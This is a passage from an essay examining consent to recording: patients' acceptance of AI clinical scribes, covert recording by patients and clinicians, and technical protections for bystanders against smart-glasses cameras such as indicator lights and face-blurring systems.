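Whether people accept a recording also depends on what they have come to discuss. Martin and Martin listed the complaints that made refusal more likely. The last row of this table covers the rest of their 637 visits, assuming no patient belonged to two groups.

| Reason for the visit | Patients | Refused filming |
|---|---|---|
| Breast problems | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Pelvic or perineal problems | 46 | 17 (37%) |
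| Anxiety or depression | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| Contraceptive or reproductive problems | 50 | 13 (26%) |
| All others | 491 | 37 (8%) |

The first group is very small, and some patients may have refused because they didn't want a physical examination filmed, a concern that doesn't apply to an audio scribe. Anxiety and depression are more relevant to scribes, because what the patient says is the sensitive part. Later British research found the same pattern. In Leicestershire in 1995 and 1996, 76 of 538 adults (14%) withheld consent to filming, and the odds of refusing were 2.5 times as high for patients with a mental health problem. The doctors also judged those who refused to be more distressed or embarrassed.

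In Howe's *Refusal of videorecording* (1997), a skilled research assistant asked patients in the waiting room, before they saw the doctor, to consent to videorecording, and a surprisingly high number refused. Refusal was more common among younger people and those who openly brought a psychological problem to the doctor. Distress was a weaker predictor, which makes sense if people refuse because of what they expect to say, since a depressed woman who has come about her knee may not expect to discuss her depression.

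Refusal often depends on the problem the patient has come in with. Of 28 refusers in Bedford who returned a questionnaire, 61% would have agreed to filming for a different problem. A clinic that enters one permanent answer in each patient's chart would therefore lose recordings that some patients would have allowed, and would keep recording others at visits they want to keep private.

Patients who don't refuse a scribe may still say less. In the NYU survey, 63.1% of patients expected to behave no differently if a scribe recorded a routine physical. But 35.0% said they were likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 40.8% when discussing sexual health and 51.5% when discussing illicit activity. The survey also found that 77.7% wanted to know whether mentioning illegal activity during a recorded visit carried legal risks. In Watford, 29.6% said a scribe would make them less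 open about their concerns, while 44.4% disagreed.

These are predictions, and people may become less cautious once a conversation gets going. Among the Bedford patients who agreed to filming, 16% said afterwards that the camera had made them less willing to talk about embarrassing matters. They were describing a real visit, but a phone on the desk may bother people less than a camera. There is separate evidence on whether recording also changes how doctors behave.

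Self-censorship is a serious problem for consent because it isn't recorded as refusal. XY, the invented patient who never mentioned the mushrooms, would count as having agreed to the scribe.

### After the recorder starts

Agreement given at the start of a visit covers things the patient hasn't yet said. Huang and colleagues studied 17 Toronto doctors, watching five at work and having the other twelve demonstrate how they used their scribes. Seven thought a scribe affected what some patients were willing to disclose. One described a patient who agreed and later asked to have the scribe switched off, which the doctor said usually happens when somebody is already in a vulnerable and stressful situation. Another had a patient who didn't want a sensitive matter recorded even after the doctor promised to delete it. The doctor had the impression that the man didn't want anyone else forming an opinion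 of him.

Some of the doctors avoided the problem by leaving the scribe off, without mentioning it, when they expected a sensitive conversation with someone new to the technology. The patient isn't secretly recorded, and a distressed patient is spared a decision. Block and colleagues had also thought that a physician should sometimes not ask, even if the patient would have agreed, because the risk to the patient was too great. But the doctor has to guess. Clinicians at NYU spoke of a "gut feeling" about who wouldn't like the scribe, and a wrong guess denies a patient the doctor's full attention at a visit where she might especially want it.

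Huang and colleagues conclude that consent to a scribe may be better understood as an "ongoing negotiation" than as a single agreement. They suggest visible pause controls and a clear sign that the scribe is recording. They interviewed doctors, most of them satisfied with their scribes, but no patients, so their evidence would miss any patient who wanted the scribe off but didn't dare to ask.

In 1985, Block and colleagues proposed a simple procedure for the same problem. The doctor asks for consent immediately before the visit, and asks immediately afterwards whether it still stands. They had noticed that patients quickly forget the recorder and may then say something unexpectedly private. In Bedford, too, 78% of the patients who agreed to filming said they forgot about the camera during the consultation. Block and colleagues also rejected blanket consent, in which patients agree when they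 register that the practice may record them at any time.

Asking the patient for consent again after the conversation would suit clinical scribes well. It takes a few seconds, and by then she knows what she is agreeing to keep. If she says no, the clinician could delete the draft note before signing it, although the vendor might already hold the audio. A second question might have helped the patient who wrote to NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), who said yes when the doctor asked but in hindsight felt "a little freaked out".

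Asking repeatedly also wears people out, as Solove says of requests for data, and the request may become a formula that nobody listens to. In Watford, 13 of 54 patients would rather not be told about a scribe at all. But only 6 wanted to give one consent for all future visits, while 36 wanted the clinic to ask at every visit or every use. The other 12 didn't want the clinic to use AI.

### Reading a high agreement rate

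*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 pilot study, reports that when two trainee doctors tried a scribe in palliative care, all 21 patients they asked agreed. With so few patients, the true refusal rate could have been as high as 13% and still left about a one in twenty chance of no refusals. Block and colleagues wondered whether patients who feel too sick to care can give valid consent, and advised only that doctors judge each case.

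Kaiser's figure comes from far more visits, so chance can't explain it. It is good evidence that a health system can tell patients about a scribe without many of them refusing it, which weakens any claim that asking would make the technology unworkable. It is also fair evidence that few patients object strongly enough to oppose their doctor. Patients who have experienced a scribe often like it. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a 2026 study, 27 of 39 patients agreed that their physician had focused on them more, and 24 would recommend the tool for other physicians. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, most survey respondents wanted a scribe at future visits, but they were mainly 70 or older, the survey didn't ask about privacy or trust, and the paper gives no response rate.

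Agreement rates leave out patients whom clinicians choose not to ask. A clinician interviewed for *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* would probably not use a scribe with patients who had delusions about devices listening to them. Another, who treated people with eating disorders, was selective at first about whom to ask, but found that the scribe wasn't the barrier they had feared. The study of 39 patients left out six others who were eligible, because they declined the survey or their physician judged them unsuitable. If doctors skip the patients most likely to refuse, the agreement rate overstates how willing patients are.

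A high agreement rate also doesn't show that patients knew what they were agreeing to. If the NYU figures held generally, a clinic that used a short description and reported 99% agreement would be recording at least 44 people, out of every 100 asked, who would have refused after a fuller description. The real number is probably lower because people find it harder to refuse a doctor than an app, but that would mean some patients agreed to the fuller description because they found it hard to refuse.

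A clinic could learn more by counting how many patients its clinicians asked and comparing refusals by doctor and by type of visit. It could also send patients an anonymous questionnaire some weeks later. Martin and Martin gave some patients a questionnaire as they left the consulting room and mailed it to others six to eight weeks later. Among patients who had agreed to be filmed, 9% of those who answered at the practice said the camera had made them less willing to discuss embarrassing matters, compared with 22% of those who answered by mail. Fewer people returned the mailed forms, so those with complaints may have been more likely to reply, but Martin and Martin suspected that patients on the doctor's premises gave the answers they thought the doctor would like. Patients asked about a scribe also answer on the premises, with the doctor in the room.

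## Covert and overt recording in the clinic

A recording is covert for anyone in it who doesn't know about it and overt for anyone who does, so the same recording can be both. If Jose Saucedo is right that nobody told him about the scribe at his clinic visit, the recording was covert for him. A patient who has agreed to a scribe knows that it is running, but a woman behind the curtain may not. An overt recording can still lack consent, as when a doctor sees a patient's phone recording on the desk, dislikes it and says nothing.

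Researchers can test whether people act differently when they know someone is recording them, but no experiment can settle whether secret recording also wrongs people who would have said and done the same things anyway.

### Whether knowing changes behavior

In an experiment published in 1990, four British general practitioners worked for a month with an unobtrusive video camera in each consulting room. The researchers recorded five randomly chosen sessions after telling the doctors and five without telling them, and compared the share of time spent on each of 27 kinds of activity. Only the share doctors spent exploring patients' own ideas differed significantly, and it was a small part of any session. The length of consultations and the number of problems covered did not differ.

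Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With 27 comparisons, chance should produce about 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 significant differences even if the doctors behaved identically in both sets of sessions. If the comparisons were independent, about three in four such experiments would show at least one. The researchers also looked separately at the first four consultations of each session, when doctors who had just heard about the recording should have been most self-conscious. They again found one significant difference out of 27, in a different activity, and it also looks like chance.

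Four doctors are too few to show that recording has no effect. A modest change might not reach statistical significance, and an average could hide a large change in one doctor. The measures tracked how doctors used their time, so a doctor who chose her words more carefully but spent as long on each activity would have looked the same.

The biggest limitation is that the doctors knew the camera was there all month. They could not tell which unannounced sessions the researchers were recording, but they knew that any might be. The experiment had no sessions without a camera, so it compared certain recording with possible recording and would have missed the effect if the doctors behaved a little better all month. They showed no sign of relaxing as the weeks passed. Between the start and end of the month, 4 of 108 comparisons differed significantly in both the announced and the unannounced sessions,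 and chance would produce about 5.

In a much larger study, *The Hawthorne Effect in Direct Observation Research with Physicians and Patients* (Goodwin, Stange and colleagues, 2017), research nurses sat in on 4,454 visits to 138 family physicians in Ohio. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in behavior caused by being watched.) Each physician was observed on two days, about four months apart. Visits were about a minute, or 10%, longer on the first day than on the second, and physicians spent a larger share of the visit taking histories and examining patients. Most likely, they were more thorough at first and then got used to the nurse. Charts showed no significant difference between 242 observed visits and the same patients' previous visits in matters such as prescriptions and referrals.

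In that study, 45% of physicians said the nurse had changed what they did, mostly slightly, but the nurses noticed a change in only 17% of them. An observer can evidently miss changes that people notice in themselves. Among patients, 74% said the nurse hadn't affected them at all. Patients who were in poorer health, less educated or not white were more likely to report an effect, which Goodwin and colleagues think may reflect mistrust. Nearly a third of the patients didn't answer the question, and those who did were more likely to be white, so the true share affected may be higher.

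Research in poorer countries has found larger effects. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a systematic review, describes a study in which interviews with patients leaving a clinic showed that care scored 13 percentage points higher after observers arrived than before. In another study, care scored a median of 16.4 points higher under observation than when actors posed as patients, although a third study found a negligible effect. *Directly Observed Care*, which argues for measuring quality through observation, reports early results in which care looked similar whether or not clinicians knew they were being observed. The mixed findings make sense if being watched has the most effect on clinicians who know how to give better care but usually don't.

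Being recorded sometimes affects people in the same way as being observed. In *The Feasibility and Acceptability of Sharing Video Recordings*, a trial at a clinic for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, none of the 14 clinicians reported that filming had harmed a visit. Some felt more accountable and thought they should be just as accountable in unrecorded visits. Most clinicians in *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, a study that recorded audio during home visits, said the recorder made little difference. A few slowed down and paid more attention to detail, and a few thought patients became less willing to raise sensitive subjects.

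Studies of how patients feel about being recorded disagree partly because they survey different people. Campbell, Sullivan and Murray (1995) cite a study in which most patients said they would feel uncomfortable during a filmed consultation. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* summarizes research in which more than 95% of filmed patients said they hadn't felt uneasy or withheld anything. Patients who agree to filming are the ones who mind it least, so their answers don't show how people would feel about a recording they hadn't agreed to. Their answers also don't rule out the self-censorship that many patients expect of themselves with a scribe.

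### Why secrecy can be wrong anyway

*Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations*, a review of research methods, describes a filmed visit in which the physician briefly left the room. The patient and his wife began talking quietly, but then she looked toward the camera and signaled to him to be quiet. The recording inhibited them, which is a drawback, but because they knew about it, they could keep private a conversation that a hidden camera would have recorded.

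If the couple would instead have gone on talking even had they remembered the camera, a hidden camera would have recorded exactly what an open one did. Secrecy would still have taken away their chance to stop talking, ask who would watch the film or have the camera switched off. The philosopher John Locke described a man who happily stays in a room without knowing that someone has locked him in. The man does what he would have done anyway, but someone else has taken away his option to leave.

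Losing an option one would never have used seems a small loss, especially if the person who made the recording deletes it unheard. This suggests that the seriousness of the wrong depends mostly on what happens to the recording. If a patient secretly records a visit and replays it once at home, that is a lesser wrong than if the recording reaches the doctor's employer, even if the doctor would have behaved the same way in both cases.

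The evidence on behavior also bears on the usual excuse for secret recording, that it shows what people are really like. If people act the same when they know they are being recorded, an open recording would show the same thing, and secrecy mainly avoids the risk that they will refuse. If they act differently, a secret recording captures words they would not have said had they known. The excuse is strongest for evidence of wrongdoing, because a clinician who insults patients is unlikely to do it while knowingly being recorded.

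### Patients who secretly record their doctors

The clinician is the bystander when the patient makes the recording. *Patients recording clinical encounters* (Elwyn, Barr and Grande, 2015) reports a survey of British adults that the researchers had announced on a BBC radio program about the practice. Of the 128 people who answered the questions on recording, 19 (15%) had secretly recorded a health professional. Another 45 would consider recording secretly, and 44 would record only with permission.

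*Audio-/Videorecording Clinic Visits for Patient's Personal Use in the United States* (Barr, Bonasia and colleagues, 2018) reports a much lower rate from a July 2017 survey of 524 adults in a US internet panel. Of these, 82 (15.6%) had recorded a visit with permission and 14 (2.7%) had done so secretly. Another 7.4% said they would consider recording without permission in future.

Chance doesn't explain the gap, since random error with samples of this size would put the British figure between about 10% and 22% and the American one between 1.5% and 4.4%. Differences in recruitment probably explain most of it. The British respondents had heard a program or seen a post about patients' recordings and were interested enough to fill in a questionnaire, and 87% had a college education. The American researchers set quotas for sex, race, ethnicity and home language to match the census, and people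 learned the topic only after clicking on the link. Differences in law may matter too, since Barr and colleagues counted 11 states where a patient needs the clinician's consent to record.

The American figure is the better guide to the general public, although panel members answer surveys for rewards and some may not have admitted to a secret recording. A rate of 2.7% would mean nearly seven million American adults.

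Surveys of doctors produce much higher numbers. Jin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Physician experiences and perceptions of patient-initiated recording in emergency departments*, surveyed 306 emergency physicians in southwestern China. In the previous year, 276 (90.2%) had encountered a patient or companion recording, and 249 of those had encountered a covert recording. Topf, Hahlweg and Scholl (2025), in *A cross-sectional online survey on oncologists’ attitudes*, found that 21 of 94 German oncologists knew of patients who had secretly recorded a consultation, and another 20 suspected it. German law requires both sides' consent to a recording, but 80 of the 94 oncologists said they didn't know the law.

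These figures are compatible with a low rate of secret recording among patients, because each doctor sees so many of them. If one patient in a thousand recorded secretly and the doctor always noticed, a doctor with 3,000 visits a year would have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once that year. The Chinese physicians also recruited one another through professional networks, so those with a grievance may have been more likely to take part.

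Jin and colleagues counted a recording as covert if the physician noticed it, for example by seeing a raised phone, or learned of it from a third party. Their figure therefore leaves out every secret recording that went undiscovered. It may also include some that never happened, since 148 physicians reported patients who denied recording when asked, and some of those patients may have been telling the truth. Under the definition based on knowledge, a covert recording becomes overt once the doctor notices it.

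Most patients who record want to hear the advice again or share it with family. In the 17 interviews that Elwyn and colleagues analyzed, people who preferred to record secretly usually feared a refusal or its consequences. One found it easier "to apologize later". Another recorded openly until the practice threatened to remove them from its list, and then began recording secretly. Others wanted evidence of bad treatment. One patient complained and mentioned a tape. The reply didn't mention the tape, but the patient found the care "exemplary" afterwards. People who preferred to ask did so partly for moral reasons and partly because a doctor who doesn't know about the recorder has no reason to be more careful.

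Tsulukidze, Grande and colleagues (2015), in *Patients Covertly Recording Clinical Encounters*, analyzed 62 articles, blog posts and forum threads from 2006 to 2013. They concluded that secret recording both results from distrust and adds to it. Some clinicians who discovered a recording described confiscating the device or dismissing the patient. One lawyer told clients to record secretly, because practices had delayed treatment for patients who asked to record or threatened to drop them. People who post about secret recording probably have stronger feelings about it than most, so the texts are better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

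It is unclear whether refusing permission to record leads to more secret recording. *Smartphone standoff* (Ryan, Weir and colleagues, 2022), a study of 20 clinicians at two Australian hospitals, says that patients who expect a refusal are likely to record covertly more often, but it bases this on earlier research, including interviews in Britain. *What are you hiding from me?* (Ryan, Weir and colleagues, 2022), which interviewed 20 patients and relatives at the same hospitals, concludes that refusal may not increase covert recording. None of them reported ever having recorded secretly, and most said they never would. This is weak reassurance, because people might not admit secret recording to a hospital researcher, especially when interviewed in a hospital bed, as some were. There is better evidence that refusal makes patients lose trust in the clinician, particularly when nobody explains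 the reason.

Several of the Australian patients wrongly believed it was illegal to record without consent. The hospitals had a written policy, but none of the 20 clinicians had used it and most did not know it existed. Elwyn, who led the British survey, has argued for years that clinics should accept patients' recordings, and later had a financial interest in the subject. *Recording consultations* (Elwyn, 2020) discloses his post as chief clinical research scientist at Abridge, the scribe vendor, which at the time made an app for patients to record their visits.

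### The reciprocity argument

One physician in the online texts responded to secret recording by sarcastically offering to "videotape every exam of every patient whether they want to or not". The serious version of the argument is that the same rule should apply to everyone in the room, and since almost nobody accepts that a doctor may secretly record a patient, a patient should not secretly record a doctor either. One Australian patient didn't want anyone to record her without her consent, and would have felt "hypocritical" doing it to a clinician.

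American recording law treats patients and clinicians alike, whether a state requires one party's consent or everyone's. In Britain, according to The Health Care Blog's *patientgate digital recordings change everything* (2014), patients can record without permission because the law regards this as a form of note keeping, but clinicians always need the patient's consent.

Most of the information is the patient's, which explains that difference better than note keeping does, since doctors have a duty to keep notes and patients don't. A participant in *A digital advocate?*, a study of rural people who had experienced homelessness, said, "You can't breach your own confidentiality". But this covers only what the conversation reveals about the patient. A recording also contains the doctor's voice and judgment, and sometimes a remark about the doctor's own life. In a hospital gym, it may show other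 patients exercising in the background.

Power, purpose and control of the file give stronger reasons to treat the two sides differently, but they don't always favor the patient.

| Secret recording | Who has power | Purpose | Who holds the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with a poor memory records her oncologist on a phone | The doctor | Listening again at home | The patient |
| The same patient uses a recording pendant | The doctor | Listening again at home | The patient and the vendor |
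| A patient records a nurse and posts an edited clip | The nurse during the visit, the patient afterwards | Embarrassing the nurse | Anyone online |
| A doctor records a patient who has threatened to sue | The doctor | The doctor's defense | The doctor or the hospital |

Power matters because a patient may depend on the doctor she would have to ask for permission to record. If her only local practice might drop her for asking, recording secretly protects her from retaliation. Doctors rarely face a comparable risk. They also write the official account of the visit, so in a dispute a patient without a recording has only her word. But clinicians can be vulnerable too. Some of the Australian clinicians feared losing their jobs if a clip reached the newspapers. Some junior staff found it hard to refuse once a senior doctor had agreed on everyone's behalf to let a family record.

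Patients don't always need to record in secret. A patient with a poor memory could ask to record, and most doctors would understand her reason. Secrecy is easier to defend if asking would defeat a legitimate purpose, such as gathering evidence of abuse. Instead of recording secretly, a doctor who fears a lawsuit can have a colleague in the room, write a careful note or ask openly to record. A clinician in the American survey said that with a patient who seemed likely to sue, "I would ask if the visit could be recorded".

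Doctors sometimes have the stronger argument about who should control the recording. Confidentiality binds the doctor but not the patient, so a patient can post an edited clip while the doctor may not be free to publish the rest of the visit in reply. Among the German oncologists who were open to offering recordings, 37 of 42 thought doctors should have access to them. A recording pendant makes the problem worse because the doctor can't know that a company holds the conversation, and people with no relationship to either the doctor or the patient may have access to it.

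The reciprocity argument is right that patients and doctors should meet the same standard, but its assumption that the standard will give the same answer for both is mistaken. If secret recording is acceptable only when someone has a serious purpose, can't safely ask and keeps the file private, some patients will meet those conditions and hardly any doctors will. A patient who posts a clip of a nurse doesn't meet them, and neither does a patient with a poor memory who has no reason to fear asking.

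A clinic that uses a scribe to record every visit has a weak case for forbidding a patient to record her own. It can still ask her not to film other people, and it can point out that its vendor works under a contract while her phone app doesn't. But if recording harms candor or trust, it does so no matter who makes the recording. The Washington State ruling that a patient had no right to a scribe's audio makes the imbalance worse, since the clinic can keep a recording that the patient helped to make but has no right to hear. Giving her a copy would remove a common reason for recording secretly. A handful of American clinics already offered patients recordings in 2018, although none of the 49 large health systems that Barr and colleagues contacted reported a policy specifically on recordings for patients.

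### From the exam room to the street

The unannounced sessions in the 1990 experiment resemble life among camera glasses more than the announced ones do, because the doctors knew they might be on film at any moment but couldn't tell when. If camera glasses become common, people on a bus will be in a similar position, except that the doctors had volunteered and knew who would watch the film and why. Every session had a camera, so the experiment can't show how behavior would change as a place went from having no cameras to possibly having one at any time.

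Doctors and patients also have a task to focus on, and many soon forget the camera. Someone who notices a stranger's glasses pointing at her in a café has no such task and no chance to get used to the wearer. Evidence from outside clinics suggests that a visible observer can change private behavior. In a World Bank blog post, Gokul describes a study that monitored household latrines with a small device. When an observer stood outside, average use rose from 2.11 to 2.71 times in the morning and from 0.53 to 1.03 in the afternoon. This setting is very different from an encounter with smart glasses, and people may simply have wanted the observer to see them using the latrine.

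The surveys of patients probably understate how often strangers would record one another in secret. Many patients ask permission to record because they want to stay on good terms with a clinician they will need again. A passenger filming a stranger on a bus has no such reason to ask. The clinical evidence about broken trust applies better to friends, colleagues and relatives, because discovering a secret recording could damage those relationships.

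The reciprocity argument also changes between strangers. A wearer who says he doesn't mind being filmed is consistent when he films others, but he is applying his own tolerance to people who may have more to lose, such as the woman who moved away from a violent husband. He also lacks the patient's special reasons for secrecy. The stranger has no power over him, the recording isn't about his own body or treatment, and he could leave the glasses off without losing anything he needs. Some people outside clinics do have those reasons. A tenant whose landlord threatens her only when they are alone has much the same case for secretly recording him, with glasses or a phone, as a patient gathering evidence of abuse.

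## Signals, refusal and automatic protection

A train passenger can object to a stranger's smart glasses only if she knows they are recording, and even a considerate wearer can't easily tell everyone in the carriage. Designers have tried three remedies: signals that show when a camera is running, ways for bystanders to refuse, and software that hides them automatically.

### What a small light can do

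A signal gives notice only if the bystander perceives it, understands it and still has time to act. The indicator light on camera glasses is weak on each point.

The recording light on camera glasses is small, so people miss it from a distance, in bright daylight or when they are facing the other way, and blind people can't see it. Many people who do see it don't know what it means. *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello et al., 2024), a study of people who wear camera glasses, attributes this to the public's limited knowledge of the product and to the ordinary-looking frame, which hides the technology. Bystanders therefore have to trust the wearer. Even people who know the product can be misled when the light is off, because on most of Meta's glasses it stays off while the AI model uses the camera to see the surroundings.

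Whether the recording light gives bystanders time to act depends on what the wearer is recording. If it comes on only as the glasses take a photo, they have no time to avoid being photographed. During a ten-minute video, a passenger who notices the light after half a minute can still turn away, move or ask the wearer to stop, though on a packed train she may only be able to ask.

When the light is on, it is good evidence that the glasses are recording. But a dishonest wearer may also have disabled it, so seeing no light is poor evidence that they aren't. Partly for this reason, European regulators doubt that a light is enough and want signals that are hard to defeat.

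An audible signal reaches blind people and people who are looking elsewhere, but not deaf people, and a noisy train may drown it out. Stuff, a technology news site, describes Nearby Glasses, an Android app that lets bystanders detect smart glasses by their distinctive Bluetooth signals. The app can show that glasses are nearby, but not whether they are recording. If the glasses become common, it could give a commuter the same warning on every journey.

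### Wearers and bystanders in China

*Mind the Gap* surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in mainland China to measure how far the two groups disagree about disclosure and protection. Both groups considered six settings: a street with travel companions, a shopping mall, an office meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym. Bystanders said what they would want to know and what protection they would expect, and wearers said what they would be willing to provide, mostly on seven-point scales.

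On average, wearers thought recording was reasonable in every setting, from 5.92 on the street to 4.17 in the gym, just above the midpoint of 4. Bystanders were more worried about their privacy (5.07) than wearers were about intruding on it (4.59).

The researchers compared bystanders and wearers on ten measures, five about information and five about protection. Across all six settings, the groups differed significantly on two: control over the sharing of recordings, and consent before recording. Bystanders wanted more of both than wearers would give. The largest gaps were in the gym, at 1.04 points for sharing, 0.98 for telling people what the recording contains and 0.81 for prior consent, and a better indicator light would address none of them.

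When asked how they would react, between 52% and 80% of bystanders, depending on the setting, said they would avoid the camera. This was the most common response, and it burdens the bystander but not the wearer. Between 31% and 51% would show their displeasure without speaking, between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop, and at most 13% would complain to someone in authority.

*Mind the Gap* reports that 65% to 90% of respondents would take some defensive action. Its abstract ties that range to sensitive settings, but the low end appears to come from the office meeting, where 35% would simply accept the recording, compared with 10% to 15% in the other settings.

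Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought the indicator light was sufficient. The researchers had first shown everyone photographs of the light and explained what it meant, so strangers in the street would probably find it even less useful. Sound was the most popular addition among bystanders (71.7%), while wearers slightly preferred telling people in person (59.7%), which appealed to only 34.5% of bystanders. Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less concerned about privacy, but bystanders' concern stayed high regardless of familiarity. If that pattern holds, wider use won't close the gap in concern between the two groups.

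Participants predicted their responses to imagined scenes, and it is easier to say on a questionnaire that you would confront a stranger than to do it. More than 80% of the participants had a university degree, and only 23.3% of the "wearers" had ever used camera glasses.

Earlier research found similar wishes. *BystandAR* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which people worried that augmented-reality glasses, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view, could identify them, and wanted a way to require permission. *Privacy Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, based on an online survey of 102 people, concludes that the need for notice and consent depends on what the glasses are doing and how the bystander knows the wearer. If so, a single rule for all recordings would be a poor fit for what people want.

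### Twelve protections and four trade-offs

In the second part of the Chinese study, 20 people rated 12 protections for effectiveness, convenience, transparency and social acceptability. They worked in ten pairs, each with a human-computer interaction researcher or designer and an owner of camera glasses. Glasses that switch off automatically in certain places received the highest ratings for privacy, with 6.8 out of 7 from the researchers and designers and 6.0 from the owners. The owners rated a ring of indicator lights 5.7 for effectiveness, while the researchers and designers rated it 3.9.

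The discussions turned up four trade-offs, and each of the 12 protections ran into at least one of them.

Making a recording signal more noticeable also makes it more disruptive. A spoken announcement interrupts everyone who hears it, and one owner said it was awkward to have a loud voice go off during a photograph.

Letting bystanders refuse with a gesture gives them more control, but it also burdens them, because they have to watch for cameras and respond to each one. Participants objected that this shifts the work from the person causing the problem to the person suffering it.

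Glasses that switch themselves off in a changing room protect bystanders but take the decision away from the owner. Some participants thought this was right, while others spoke of "deliberately crippled products".

Measures that make recording more accountable can also expose bystanders further. A platform could notify people whenever their faces appeared in an uploaded video, but it would first need a database of their faces, which is a larger risk to them than most single videos.

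Preferences varied by setting. In public places, 80% of participants chose the ring of lights and none of the owners chose gestures. For meetings and similar settings, half of the researchers chose spoken alerts. In places such as gyms and changing rooms, 60% to 70% chose automatic shutoff. *Mind the Gap* therefore proposes glasses that recognize their surroundings and adjust. They would show lights in the street and blur faces if a crowd gathers there, negotiate with colleagues' phones in a meeting, and stop recording in a changing room.

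Nobody has built this system. Its software would have to recognize the setting correctly, and participants pointed out that GPS can't tell one floor of a building from another. The street rule is also weakly supported. Participants favored lights there largely because asking a crowd is impractical, which doesn't show that lights inform the crowd.

### Refusing before the picture

People who don't want to appear in pictures could tell cameras in advance. Aditya, Sen and colleagues (2016) built a system for this called *I-Pic*. Suppose a woman allows photographs among friends but not in public. Her phone announces its presence over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. When a nearby camera running I-Pic takes a picture, its software checks whether any face in it matches the visual signature of an I-Pic user nearby. If she is in the picture and has refused, the software covers her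 face.

The check could itself expose people, since the camera would compare strangers' faces with a list. I-Pic avoids this with secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets two devices compute an answer together without showing each other their data. The camera learns the woman's choice if she is in the picture, and otherwise neither device learns anything.

I-Pic can protect only people who have installed it, supplied a visual signature and brought their phones, and only from participating cameras. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) add in *BLINDSPOT* that I-Pic sends images to a cloud service to be edited, which causes delays and doesn't work without a connection.

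Their own system lets a bystander refuse on the spot and does all the processing on the recording device, which was a phone in their tests. If she swipes a hand across her face from left to right, the software blurs her face in about 0.16 seconds, but only within three meters. Swiping the other way removes the blur. She could instead carry a small coded light or a radio tag. The tag works in any lighting and attracts less attention, but it takes about two seconds and costs more.

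In a crowd, someone nearby could change the woman's setting with a gesture, by accident or on purpose, so the software checks that each signal comes from close to the face it affects. The software cannot protect someone who hasn't noticed the camera and carries no tag.

### Blurring everyone first

A camera can also hide everyone by default and reveal only those who agree. SITARA, a prototype that *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026) presents, works in this way:

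1. The glasses find each face and blur it before saving the video. They store the original face in encrypted form, with an encrypted numerical description of it.
2. The wearer's phone can replace the blur with a synthetic face, so that the video looks more natural.
3. If the wearer wants a real face back, the phone sends the encrypted description and the locked key to a trusted third party, an organization independent of the wearer.
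4. That organization compares the description with those of people who have registered and asks the person who matches. If she agrees, it releases the key to her face, and the phone restores it.

Under this arrangement, a bystander who does nothing stays blurred, whereas with I-Pic she stays visible. She doesn't quite have sole control, though, because the organization can release the key. She has to trust the organization, which can ask her only if she has registered her face.

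The developers tested the blurring on about 16,500 video frames. SITARA found 95.3% of the faces, compared with 97.4% for an existing tool called EgoBlur, according to the project's code repository, SYSNET-LUMS's *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses*. It found 99.7% with one face in view but 91.7% with five. If the five-face rate held for 20 passengers, one or two would remain recognizable in a typical frame.

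Processing also takes time and power. A 10-second clip took about 14 seconds to process and used 1.68 times as much energy as plain recording. Adding synthetic faces raised these figures to 23 seconds and 2.8 times. The tests used a small hobbyist computer in place of glasses, and a dedicated chip might do better.

*See Me If You Can* (2026) reports interviews with nine wearers and nine bystanders who had tried this kind of default blurring. The bystanders called it essential and wanted stronger anonymization. The wearers appreciated the safeguards but found the blurring visually limiting, and wanted to switch it on only when it was relevant. A stranger can't tell from the outside whether an optional blur is working, which is also a problem with indicator lights.

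The bystanders had good reason to want more than a blurred face, since software can recognize people by their clothes, outline and walk. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers the whole body with a grey rectangle. In a test with 20 people, recognition software that saw only their outlines picked the right person 38.2% of the time. With rectangles, its accuracy fell to 10.9%, about the same as guessing. A cruder method still scored 17.4%, so the rectangles reveal a little about identity. DeepPrivacy2, which repaints people but keeps their outlines, hardly reduced recognition, at 37.1%.

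MIRAGE can also replace the rectangle with a synthetic person who moves like the original. To do so, it alters the proportions and movements of a simplified skeleton and sends that skeleton to a cloud service. The resulting video can still help identify the person because it preserves some of how they move. When Umair and colleagues trained recognition software on the altered skeletons, it identified 26.2% of walkers from a group of 50, compared with 90.3% for unaltered skeletons and 1.9% for guessing.

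MIRAGE found 97.6% of the people counted in the same kind of test used to evaluate SITARA. That test mostly counted the main subjects of each clip. When Umair and colleagues counted everyone visible, including small figures in the background, the rate fell to 87.4%. The people MIRAGE misses are disproportionately those the wearer has no connection with. It also works less well when wearers turn their heads quickly, as people wearing glasses often do, and it took 20.7 seconds to process a 10-second clip.

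### Recognizing the conversation partner

Corbett and colleagues' BystandAR system uses the wearer's gaze to decide which faces to hide. It runs on the HoloLens 2, a headset with eye tracking. The software first treats everyone in view as a bystander. If the wearer looks at someone's face at least 25% of the time, or 15% while the wearer is speaking, the software reclassifies that person as the subject of the conversation. It masks all the other faces before any app receives the picture, and masks the subject too whenever the wearer looks away.

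In tests with 16 participants, BystandAR masked 98.14% of bystanders' faces and left the subject visible 96.27% of the time. Stricter thresholds raised the masking rate to 99.32% but lowered the subject's visibility to 93.63%. These masking rates count faces frame by frame. At the 98.14% rate, a bystander in view throughout a one-minute video at 30 frames per second would be exposed in about 33 of its 1,800 frames, and a face search may need only one clear frame.

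About half of the exposures came from movement. To save computing power, the headset checks for faces only every eighth frame. Corbett and colleagues calculate that a face moving faster than 0.97 meters per second could leave its mask before the next check, and most people walk faster than that. In a separate comparison, the protection rate fell from 97.3% with still bystanders to 88.3% with a moving one, although movement made no visible difference in the main sessions. A wearer could also deliberately expose a stranger by staring at him, which the stranger would probably notice.

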